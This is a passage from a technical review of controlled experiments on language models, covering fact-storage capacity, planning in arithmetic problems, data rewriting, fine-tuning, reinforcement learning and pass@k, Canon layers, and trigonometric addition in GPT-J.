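Part 3.3 (2024) measures how many facts a network can hold. The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among *n* options is worth log₂(*n*) bits. Each invented person has one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The work city adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. Apart from the name, a person therefore amounts to

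log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with between 1 million and 500 million weights on facts about up to 10 million invented people, and used the loss on names and facts to calculate how many bits each network had stored. At every size, the best networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. The figure was about the same for deep and shallow networks, and even for networks without the feedforward layers that normally follow attention.

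It holds only under certain conditions:

- Each fact has to appear about 1,000 times in training, although the wording can vary. With 100 appearances, capacity falls to about 1 bit per weight.
- The weights need enough precision. Rounding them from 16 bits to 8 after training cost almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.
- Most of the text has to be worth remembering. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts was 20 times lower. With 1,000 appearances, the loss was only a factor of 1.3.

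In the last condition, adding a special token to the start of every useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could have the same effect in real data, since a model could learn which sites are rich in facts.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, enough for the facts about roughly 290 million invented people. If each fact appears 100 times in training, the number falls to about 150 million people, and if the training data also contains the junk, it falls to about 7 million. All three figures are extrapolations, since the largest network in the experiments had only half a billion weights.

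Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they put at 20.5 billion words at most. Their conclusion depends on how much knowledge each word carries. The biography of Anya Briar Forger has 54 words in its original form and carries about 0.9 bits per word. At that density, 20.5 billion words would contain about 18 billion bits, somewhat more than 14 billion. Wikipedia alone, with 4.5 billion words, would contain far less than 14 billion bits.

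Newer measurements give different constants. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models of different sizes on random sequences and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. They counted everything the models stored, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, not the English sentences around them, which may explain part of the gap. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another kind of transformer memorising random labels and found only 0.78 bits per weight. In each study capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the proportionality looks more general than the figure of 2 bits per weight.

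*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, citing a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. That range alone makes the estimated size uncertain by a factor of two, even before accounting for how often the facts appeared in training.

Other researchers have reused the biographies to compare network designs. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) ran the test on looped transformers, which pass their activity through the same layers several times, adding computation without adding weights. Looping didn't increase their capacity to store facts, as *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) notes.

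In Part 3.3, a network trained on 40 rewritten versions of each biography stored nearly as many facts per weight as one trained on the standard data, which suggests that variety takes up almost no capacity. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), however, found that two formats competed in a model with 35 million weights. The training data presented facts about 15,000 invented people both as biographies and as questions with answers. The model answered almost all the questions correctly, but recalled the biographies less well than a model in which each format had its own set of tokens.

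The model probably hadn't run out of space. If each person took about 48 bits, all 15,000 would need around 0.7 million bits, about 1% of the model's capacity at 2 bits per weight. Rewriting may have meant that the model needed more training, or it may have led the model to store the same facts twice.

### Planning in school arithmetic

Part 2.1 (2024), by Ye, Xu and colleagues, finds that a network can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it out when the prompt contains all the information it needs. This is evidence against a conclusion that Part 3.2 might suggest, that language models can't reason without writing out every step.

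The training data are arithmetic word problems about schools, classrooms and backpacks. A program draws a random graph of quantities that depend on one another, describes each dependency in a sentence, shuffles the sentences and asks for one of the quantities. A much simplified problem might be:

Each gym has 5 more desks than each music room. Each art room has 3 desks. Each music room has twice as many desks as each art room. How many desks does each music room have?

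The shortest solution calculates the art room (3) and then the music room (2 × 3 = 6). It leaves out the gym, which the question doesn't require. All the training solutions are of this kind, with one calculation per step. Results are remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.

Ye and colleagues controlled the number of steps in each problem. Networks trained on problems of up to 21 steps got 99% of new ones right, and about 80% on the hardest tests, which went up to 32 steps. They also kept the patterns of the test solutions out of the training data. There are at least 90 trillion such patterns, far too many for a network with about 100 million weights to memorise.

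On ordinary test problems, the network's correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. To leave out an irrelevant quantity, a network has to identify it as irrelevant before reaching the point where it could calculate it. Ye and colleagues used probes to test whether the network's internal state encoded which quantities the answer required before the network had written anything. The probes were 99.6% accurate on 21-step problems and 95.5% accurate on 32-step problems.

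The probes also predicted the network's mistakes. The researchers made the network err more often by generating a problem and then changing which quantity had to be found. In one set of 1,280 unnecessary quantities that the network calculated, the probe had wrongly marked about 80% as necessary before the network began its solution. So the probes must have picked up something related to the network's own plan, not just the correct answer. To show that the network uses this information, the researchers would have to change it and see whether the solution changed too.

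Their stronger claim is that the network works out how all the quantities depend on one another before it reaches the question, including those the answer doesn't require. The evidence for the timing is less convincing. To test a pair of quantities, the researchers added a description of the pair to the end of the problem. The probe then gave the right answer about 99% of the time, but the network might have worked out the dependency only when it reached the description.

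Depth mattered more than size. A network with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many weights. This makes sense if planning takes several operations in sequence, since each layer can build on the results of the one before.

Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. Their network trained only on these problems, so it had far more practice at this kind of planning than web text would provide. Although a transformer can learn to plan without writing, training on web text doesn't ensure that it will. In Part 4.2 (2025), Allen-Zhu tested models trained on a trillion tokens of web-based text. Each prompt gave three birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Transformers with 8 billion weights were right about 50%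 of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 unrelated tokens.

### Rewriting the web

Part 3.1 makes the most practical recommendation in the series, that developers have a small language model rewrite important but rare text before pretraining. At Nvidia, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Nemotron-CC*, which turned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 6.3 trillion tokens of training data, including 1.9 trillion that a language model with 12 billion weights had rewritten. The model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia. It turned high-quality pages into Wikipedia-style text, questions with answers, condensed passages and lists of facts.

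Allen-Zhu describes this in Part 4.2 as an application of the idea from Part 3.1. Su and colleagues instead trace their method to earlier work on rephrasing web text. They rewrite good pages because repeating the same tokens brings little benefit after about four passes.

To compare datasets, Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. In every run, 73% of the tokens came from the dataset being tested and the rest from a fixed mixture of other sources. The model trained on the best version of Nemotron-CC, nearly half of which was rewritten as questions and answers, averaged 60.1% on ten benchmarks. The models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two heavily filtered collections without rewriting, averaged 57.0% and 53.2%.

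Su and colleagues changed the filtering as well as rewriting text. They combined three classifiers to find good pages, and stopped applying the usual hand-written filters to those pages. Such choices can matter a lot. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu contain no rewritten text, yet their scores differ by 3.8 points, more than the 3.1 points by which the best version of Nemotron-CC beats DCLM. The full Nemotron-CC dataset, about 30% of it rewritten, scored 53.0% on MMLU, about the same as DCLM's 53.4%, although it also includes many lower-quality pages. Su and colleagues also found in separate tests that rephrasing improves results, which is better evidence for rewriting than the comparison between datasets.

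Even if rewriting caused the whole gain, the mechanism might not be the one in Part 3.1. The best version of Nemotron-CC led DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions, as does some of the rewritten text. The models may have benefited from practice with the format, much as adding questions to pretraining helped in the biography experiments. Varied wording could also have helped by attaching facts more firmly to names. Comparing questions with plain paraphrases of the same pages would help separate the two effects.

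## Experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or solve problems more reliably. Researchers disagree about whether this later training adds abilities or only brings out those the model already has. This is hard to settle for a deployed model, because a skill that seems new may come from similar problems in its pretraining data. In a controlled environment, researchers know which skills pretraining covered.

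### Fine-tuning as a thin change

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers known abilities and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. They built some with Tracr, which converts a program directly into transformer weights, and trained the others on strings from an invented grammar.

In the main experiment, a network learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the pretraining examples for this task asked about the letter *a* and only 0.1% about *b*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. This gave the network a shortcut, since it could keep counting *a* and add one. They call a small added step like this a wrapper.

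After fine-tuning, the network gave correct answers only when the test strings also had the shortcut, and it no longer answered questions about *a* correctly. It seemed to have forgotten how to count *a*, but three tests suggested otherwise:

- Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to bring back much of its ability to count *a*.
- A probe could still read the number of *a*s from the network's internal activity.
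- When the researchers trained it to count *a* again, it needed about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had learned to count *b* from the start needed about 4,500, and only managed it with a higher learning rate.

The difference in the third test was modest. Networks that were trained more often to count *b* during pretraining recovered much faster, between 100 and 1,000 steps.

The result also depends on how the researchers fine-tuned. The shortcut made a wrapper possible, and the learning rates were 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of the two rates, the probe for *a* became less accurate in networks that had rarely been trained on *b*. When the researchers also removed the shortcut, a Tracr network's attention shifted away from *a*. Fine-tuning can therefore change the underlying computation, but may not if a small adjustment is enough.

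Jain and colleagues also pretrained language models on simple children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After both models were trained on twists for 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the other in 31%. The percentages are noisy (another model went from 88% down to 50% and back up to 75%), but the fine-tuned models consistently relearned twists faster than the other model learned them. Jain and colleagues warn that safety training may be just as superficial, so that fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task could undo it. Park and colleagues' image models likewise had abilities that ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

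### Learning to correct mistakes

Light fine-tuning may struggle to add a skill for the same reason it fails to remove one. Ye and colleagues tested this in Part 2.2 (2024) of "Physics of Language Models", using the school arithmetic problems from Part 2.1. The most common mistake in these problems is to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted such mistakes into the training solutions, each followed by a "go back" marker and the correct step.

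The networks trained on problems of up to 15 steps. On 23-step problems, a network pretrained on error-free solutions was right 78% of the time. Accuracy rose to 92% when each step in the pretraining solutions had a 20% chance of a mistake, and to 94% when the chance was 50%, with the same number of training tokens. The networks didn't learn to make more mistakes. Those trained at the 20% rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

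The researchers then fine-tuned the network pretrained on error-free solutions, using the data with corrected mistakes. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Accuracy on 23-step problems was between 63% and 79%, depending on the settings, so fine-tuning helped very little at best and sometimes made the network worse. Updating all the weights raised accuracy to 88%, but took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

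The network could already detect many of its mistakes. A probe that added very few trainable weights predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when the researchers made the network try again each time the probe detected a mistake, the network's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, which suggests that finding the right alternative is a separate skill.

Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should put corrected mistakes in the pretraining data. An easy way to make such data is to insert a later step of the solution too early and mark it as a mistake, which worked almost as well as inserting real errors. Their results rule out small add-ons as a substitute, at least for this task, but Ye and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, in which a network practises on its own attempts. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang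 and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from Akter and others, who found that reasoning examples in pretraining brought benefits that the same examples couldn't fully provide later. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu also recommends introducing reasoning examples early.

### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the update makes the better answers more likely. A common method called GRPO compares the answers to the same problem:

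advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes six answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers. If all six answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that is right once in 100 tries will get at least one of six answers right about 6% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a model that is right once in 10,000 tries.

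To see whether training has added an ability, researchers often compare the model with the base model, meaning the version before reinforcement learning, and give both many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

If training raises *p* from 5% to 50%, pass@1 rises tenfold, but pass@128 was already 99.9% and can hardly improve. Researchers call this sharpening. If training raises *p* from 0.01% to 1%, pass@128 rises from 1.3% to 72%. Many researchers would call that a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem about once in 10,000 tries.

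### Controlling every stage of training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything their networks learned from. Their arithmetic word problems resemble Ye and colleagues', and the number of operations sets the difficulty. They pretrained networks with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the networks further with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In their tests, an answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

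On problems with 2–10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the researchers used for training. On harder problems, training on 11–14 operations always improved pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence, where the base model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Given how GRPO calculates updates, this range may work best because the model has little to improve on much easier problems and almost never earns a reward on much harder ones.

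The best evidence for a new ability comes from the tests with 15–20 operations. The base model solved almost none of these in 128 tries, and a network trained on 11–14 operations had never seen a problem that long. Results in the 11–14 range are less convincing on their own, because the researchers chose a range where the base model had some success.

A second experiment tested whether reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to another setting. In pretraining, the network saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the network failed to transfer its skill. At 1%, it could solve even 20-operation problems there. Since 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, the threshold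 may depend on the number of training tokens from the second setting rather than their share of the data.

Zhang and colleagues also added mid-training, a stage of ordinary next-token prediction on problems with 11–14 operations. With the same total compute, mid-training and reinforcement learning together beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations, while using most of it for reinforcement learning was better for 15–20.

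### Combining two known functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) examines whether a language model can learn to combine skills it already has. Each skill is a function that changes a string of letters. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* repeats its first letter, then *f* turns "cat" into "tac", and *g* turns "tac" into "ttac".

The model first learned the individual functions through next-token prediction. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of only two functions. The model learned to solve new pairs, and its accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% on combinations of three and reached 15% on combinations of four. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual steps.

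Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't produce this ability, and neither did next-token training on the two-function problems. The ability appeared only when the model already knew the functions and the rewards depended on combining them. Other experiments support the need to train on combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models mostly failed at problems that required combining two skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills improves combined tasks less reliably.

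*Select and Improve* (2026) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its models had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless supervised training had already included some two-part chains, even though the model could solve the individual parts. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which a model can sometimes get right by chance or by using patterns learned in pretraining. A model that starts with three to five parts may never earn a reward.

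Yuan and colleagues' model might also have already been able to combine functions, given more tries. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) address this objection in an environment where they know the pretraining data and can check every step. They pretrained a transformer on chains of symbol replacements and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with far more tries. Training the network on its own correct answers helped at first, but then progress stalled.

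### ScaleLogic

The next experiment controls only the later stage of training, since it starts with an existing language model, Qwen3-4B. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained this model on logic problems generated by ScaleLogic, a program they created. Each problem gives a set of facts and rules, such as "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. The program breaks the proof of each of the other three by removing or reversing one fact or rule, so the model can't easily find the answer without checking the proofs.

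The researchers varied the depth of the proof and the kinds of rules. The simplest problems had only "if–then" rules. Harder versions added "and", "not", "or" and finally rules about everyone. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy followed a power law:

steps ∝ depth^γ

The exponent γ rose from 1.05 for the simplest rules to 2.60 for the full set. Doubling the depth therefore doubled the training time for the simplest rules and multiplied it by six for the full set.

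γ also depended on how the researchers chose and ordered the problems. In the version with "if–then" and "and", it was 1.70 when they mixed all depths, 1.33 when they gradually increased the depth, and 2.36 when they used only the deepest problems. This fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to train on problems at the edge of the model's competence and make them harder as it improves.

Training on the full set of rules raised the model's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%. With the two simplest sets, the average levelled off at around 52%. Tianle Wang and colleagues report that neither supervised fine-tuning nor rewards unrelated to correctness produced the same gains, so the model must have benefited from working out correct answers. However, the benchmark scores are averages over eight tries, so they measure how reliably the model answers,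 not whether it solved problems it couldn't solve before.

On the logic problems themselves, training on deeper proofs let the model solve deeper proofs. Accuracy fell to chance (25% with four options) at about three times the training depth, so a model trained on proofs of up to 14 steps would be guessing on proofs of about 42 steps. The model had learned to reason well beyond its training depth, but it had not learned a procedure that works at any depth.

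### The dispute over sharpening

The controlled experiments are relevant to a dispute about large models that began in 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one try, but their advantage shrank as the number of tries increased, and the range of problems they could solve often narrowed during training. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new kinds of reasoning.

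*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for sharpening. The researchers made the base model Olmo-3-7B start its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%, and the base and trained models differed most in their first two tokens.

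They traced the effect to the mid-training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" there and repeated the training, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy instead of 2%. The model had evidently learned to reason before reinforcement learning, which mostly taught it to start its answers the right way.

This is strong causal evidence, but it concerns problems the base model could already solve once it started well. Yuan and colleagues make the same objection to Yue and colleagues' comparison, because pass@k has little room to improve on tasks the base model already does well. Reinforcement learning also raised pass@k on their string problems, where the base model did badly. Zhang and colleagues reproduced both outcomes in the same networks by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

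These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do when two conditions hold: pretraining has taught the model the component skills but left it poor at combining them, and the training problems require combinations that it sometimes gets right. Mathematics benchmarks often fail the first condition because base models have already practised similar problems. The second fails when the training problems involve only isolated skills or are so hard that the model never earns a reward. This explanation fits the disagreement well, but nobody can fully test it on models like those Yue and colleagues studied without knowing how much practice pretraining gave them.

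The dispute is partly about what counts as new. In most of the successful cases, the model combined familiar steps in longer or unfamiliar ways. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested models on programming problems after reinforcement learning. The models could solve harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills, but their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution.

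## Tests of toy-model predictions in larger language models

Researchers can check a small-model result against larger language models in three main ways. They can use it to predict the outcome of a large training run, look for the same mechanism inside an existing model, or train a model on the synthetic data and see whether it then learns natural text better. The attention experiments on Pythia and the measurements of superposition in open models are examples of the second approach. Predictions about large training runs are rarer, because testing one can cost millions of dollars.

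### Five tasks for comparing network designs

The best example of such a prediction comes from the "Physics of Language Models" series. In Part 4.1 (2025), Allen-Zhu compared network designs by training small networks, with up to about 100 million weights, on five synthetic tasks:

- Depo tests how many steps a network can follow. The prompt lists which item comes after which, in random order, and the network must name the item *k* steps after a given one. If A follows C, D follows A, B follows D and C follows B, the item three steps after A is C.
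- Brevo tests how many branches a network can follow at once. The prompt describes a graph of dependencies, and the network must list everything that one item depends on, starting with the items that depend on nothing else.
- Capo is the fact-storage test from Part 3.3, with only 100 appearances of each biography.
- Mano combines stored facts. The network does arithmetic with remainders after division by 23. For example, 5 × 7 + (3 − 9) is 29, which leaves 6.
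- Lano uses strings from invented grammars.

Allen-Zhu chose the tasks by four rules. A task must be hard enough to need several layers, which excludes simple copying. The network must answer without writing out intermediate steps, because these would turn a hard question into a series of easy ones. The tests shouldn't depend on inputs longer than those in training, since success on longer inputs varies too much between seeds. The skill should also be useful in practice, which excludes adding ten-digit numbers because a model can use a calculator.

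The training data include plenty of problems of intermediate difficulty so that small networks learn each skill reliably. This makes differences between designs easy to see, but those differences may not matter in a model trained on web text.

### Canon layers

The experiments led Allen-Zhu to the Canon layer, a small addition to a network that mixes each token's vector with the vectors of the three tokens before it:

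h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector of the token at position *t*, w₀ to w₃ are lists of trainable weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for the current token and 2, 0 and 4 for the previous three, starting with the most recent. If its weights are 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the new value is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0.4 = 2.4. Each coordinate has its own four weights, which are the same at every position.

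In the full version, each layer of the network has Canon layers before and inside attention, and before and inside the small network that follows it. Together they add only about 0.1% to the number of weights.

An ordinary transformer can move information between tokens only through attention, even when the tokens are adjacent. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier attention head that only passes information from each token to the next. A Canon layer can do this directly. This can't fully explain the improvement on multi-step problems, though, because Canon layers in the network's first layer alone produced only a small part of it.

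On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers at least doubled the number of steps a transformer could follow. They also helped linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory and update it after each token. A linear model therefore does the same amount of computation for each token, while a transformer does more as the text gets longer because it keeps every earlier token available.

Allen-Zhu tested three linear designs. The simplest, gated linear attention (GLA), lets old memories fade and adds new ones. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) also corrects what it has already stored, and Mamba2 uses a different update rule that is also more elaborate than GLA's. Canon layers raised the number of steps GLA could follow from one to four. With them, GLA matched GDN and outperformed Mamba2, which suggested that GDN and Mamba2 had done better than GLA mainly because they mixed neighbouring tokens.

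### Checking the predictions with up to 8 billion weights

In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of natural text. At first, the results didn't confirm the toy-model predictions, because changing only the starting weights or data order could shift benchmark scores by 2–4 points, and the gains from Canon layers were generally smaller than that.

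Part 4.2 repeats the comparison with far more data. Allen-Zhu released the results by December 2025 and published the paper in November 2026. The study covers 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights, trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, the web collection that contains rewritten text. Sixteen were transformers, half of them with Canon layers. Allen-Zhu trained each version at two learning rates and gave matched models the same data in the same order.

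| Weights and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks, without → with Canon | MMLU, without → with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The gains are small but consistent. The model with Canon layers had the higher average score across 13 benchmarks in all eight matched comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 256 times. In every row of the table, the worse of the two Canon models scored higher than the better of the two ordinary ones.

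The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model first reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score. MMLU scores fluctuate by 2–3 points between checkpoints, so an unusually high score at one checkpoint could exaggerate the saving. But at 8 billion weights, smoothing the curve changed the figure only slightly, to between 25.5% and 28.1%. The method may also understate the saving, because the learning rate falls towards the end of training, which usually improves scores. The ordinary model's final score benefits fully from this, while the Canon model reached the same score when its learning rate was still about a fifth of its peak.

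Canon layers slow each training step, so they reduce computing time by less than they reduce the number of tokens. In the original code, the slowdown was about 13%, so training on 30% fewer tokens would take about 20% less time. With newer code, the slowdown was only 2–3% in a model with 4 billion weights.

The transformers with Canon layers also applied RoPE, the usual method of encoding token positions, to only a quarter of the coordinates that normally carry it. On the synthetic tasks, this worked better with Canon layers than full RoPE did, but the large runs don't separate the effect of reducing RoPE from that of adding Canon layers.

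Part 4.2 used better data than the earlier test and at least ten times as many tokens. Allen-Zhu can't say which of these made the gains from Canon layers visible, but the earlier failure to find them evidently didn't mean that the layers are ineffective.

The other 48 models were used to test the predictions about linear designs, with improved versions of GLA and GDN and the same amount of memory for all three designs.

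| Prediction from the synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion weights, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | not visible | confirmed |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | not visible | confirmed in almost every case |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | all within the noise | confirmed |
| Linear models are worse at finding information in the prompt | visible, but less clear | confirmed |
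| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly than transformers | no model learned two steps | no model reliably learned two steps |

The third row is the most surprising. Without the added Canon layers, GDN led GLA at every size, by up to 1.1 points in average score across 13 benchmarks. With them, their averages were within 0.3 points of each other and their loss curves nearly coincided, though GDN kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion weights.

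Part 4.1 reports that Canon layers never hurt performance, but at 1.3 billion weights they lowered Mamba2's MMLU score by 2–3 points throughout the second half of training.

Someone who knew earlier work could also have guessed that Canon layers would improve transformers. Primer, an earlier transformer, already used short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring tokens) inside attention, and Mamba, GLA and GDN used them too. The ranking of the linear models would have been harder to guess, but Allen-Zhu added the GDN experiments to Part 4.1 in a revision, so it is less clear that this prediction came before the large runs.

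Allen-Zhu both made and tested the predictions, and varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. Training one model with 8 billion weights costs about $100,000, so repeating every run would have been very expensive. The code, the scores and the weights of the 16 transformers are public. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B, have since added short convolutions, but that alone doesn't show how much the convolutions help.

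### Finding a birth year in the prompt

The linear models often matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks, so their weakness at finding information hardly showed. Allen-Zhu therefore wrote prompts that gave five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the first person's birth year.

Without the unrelated text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of it, transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion weights was right 68% of the time, compared with over 97% for both transformers of that size. The linear models had more than enough memory to hold five names and dates. Allen-Zhu thinks they are slow to learn what to keep because the question comes only after the unrelated text. A transformer doesn't have this problem because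 it can look back at every token.

A common retrieval test does not reveal the weakness. In this test, models must find an artificial sentence, such as one about a "special magic number", that stands out from the surrounding text. With 500 tokens of text, all the models found it more than 99% of the time.

The last row of the table covers two-step questions like the earlier one about Bob and Ann, where the model must find one person's birth year through another's. Even without unrelated text, only the transformers with 8 billion weights scored more than 5 points above guessing. The models could look up a single birth year almost perfectly, so the extra step must have caused the difficulty. Neither adding worked examples to the prompt nor combining attention with linear layers made a noticeable difference.

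These were base models with at most 8 billion weights, and they had to answer without writing down the intermediate name. The result doesn't apply to frontier systems, which are much larger and have had far more training. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn to answer two-step questions, but points out that researchers comparing designs would then face the same problem with three-step questions.

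Allen-Zhu concludes that synthetic tasks are better than natural pretraining for comparing designs, partly because each run costs 100 to 1,000 times less. That is reasonable for skills that affordable models don't learn from web text, such as multi-step reasoning. But because they don't learn it, nobody can yet check the synthetic results for this skill against natural training, so this part of the argument depends on the success of the other predictions.

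### How language models add

A large training run can confirm that a design change works without showing why. Other researchers look inside existing models for mechanisms already found in small ones. The rotation method for addition that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network is a good one to look for, because they described it exactly and language models also have to add numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These models learned arithmetic from ordinary text, not from a table of sums. They represent each number partly by its size, as a position along a line, and partly by angles on several circles. The researchers modelled the vector of a number *a* as a weighted combination of

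a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix, because the numbers circle round as they move along the line.

On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36°, so numbers with the same last digit have the same angle. To add 27 and 45, the model would combine 7 × 36° = 252° with 5 × 36° = 180°. The total is 432°, or 72° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for a last digit of 2. The circle with T = 100 gives the approximate position within the hundred, and the line distinguishes 72 from 172.

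To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's vector with the one for the original number. The full vector raised the score of the original answer by 8.3. A version rebuilt from only the helix's nine numbers raised it by 7.2, while one compressed to nine numbers by a standard method raised it by 6.1, so the helix preserved more of the information that mattered for addition. The helix did worse than the standard method on multiplication, whole-number division and a simple equation, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways.

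In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but there are other ways to combine them, and the pizza algorithm is one example. The evidence was weaker in Llama.

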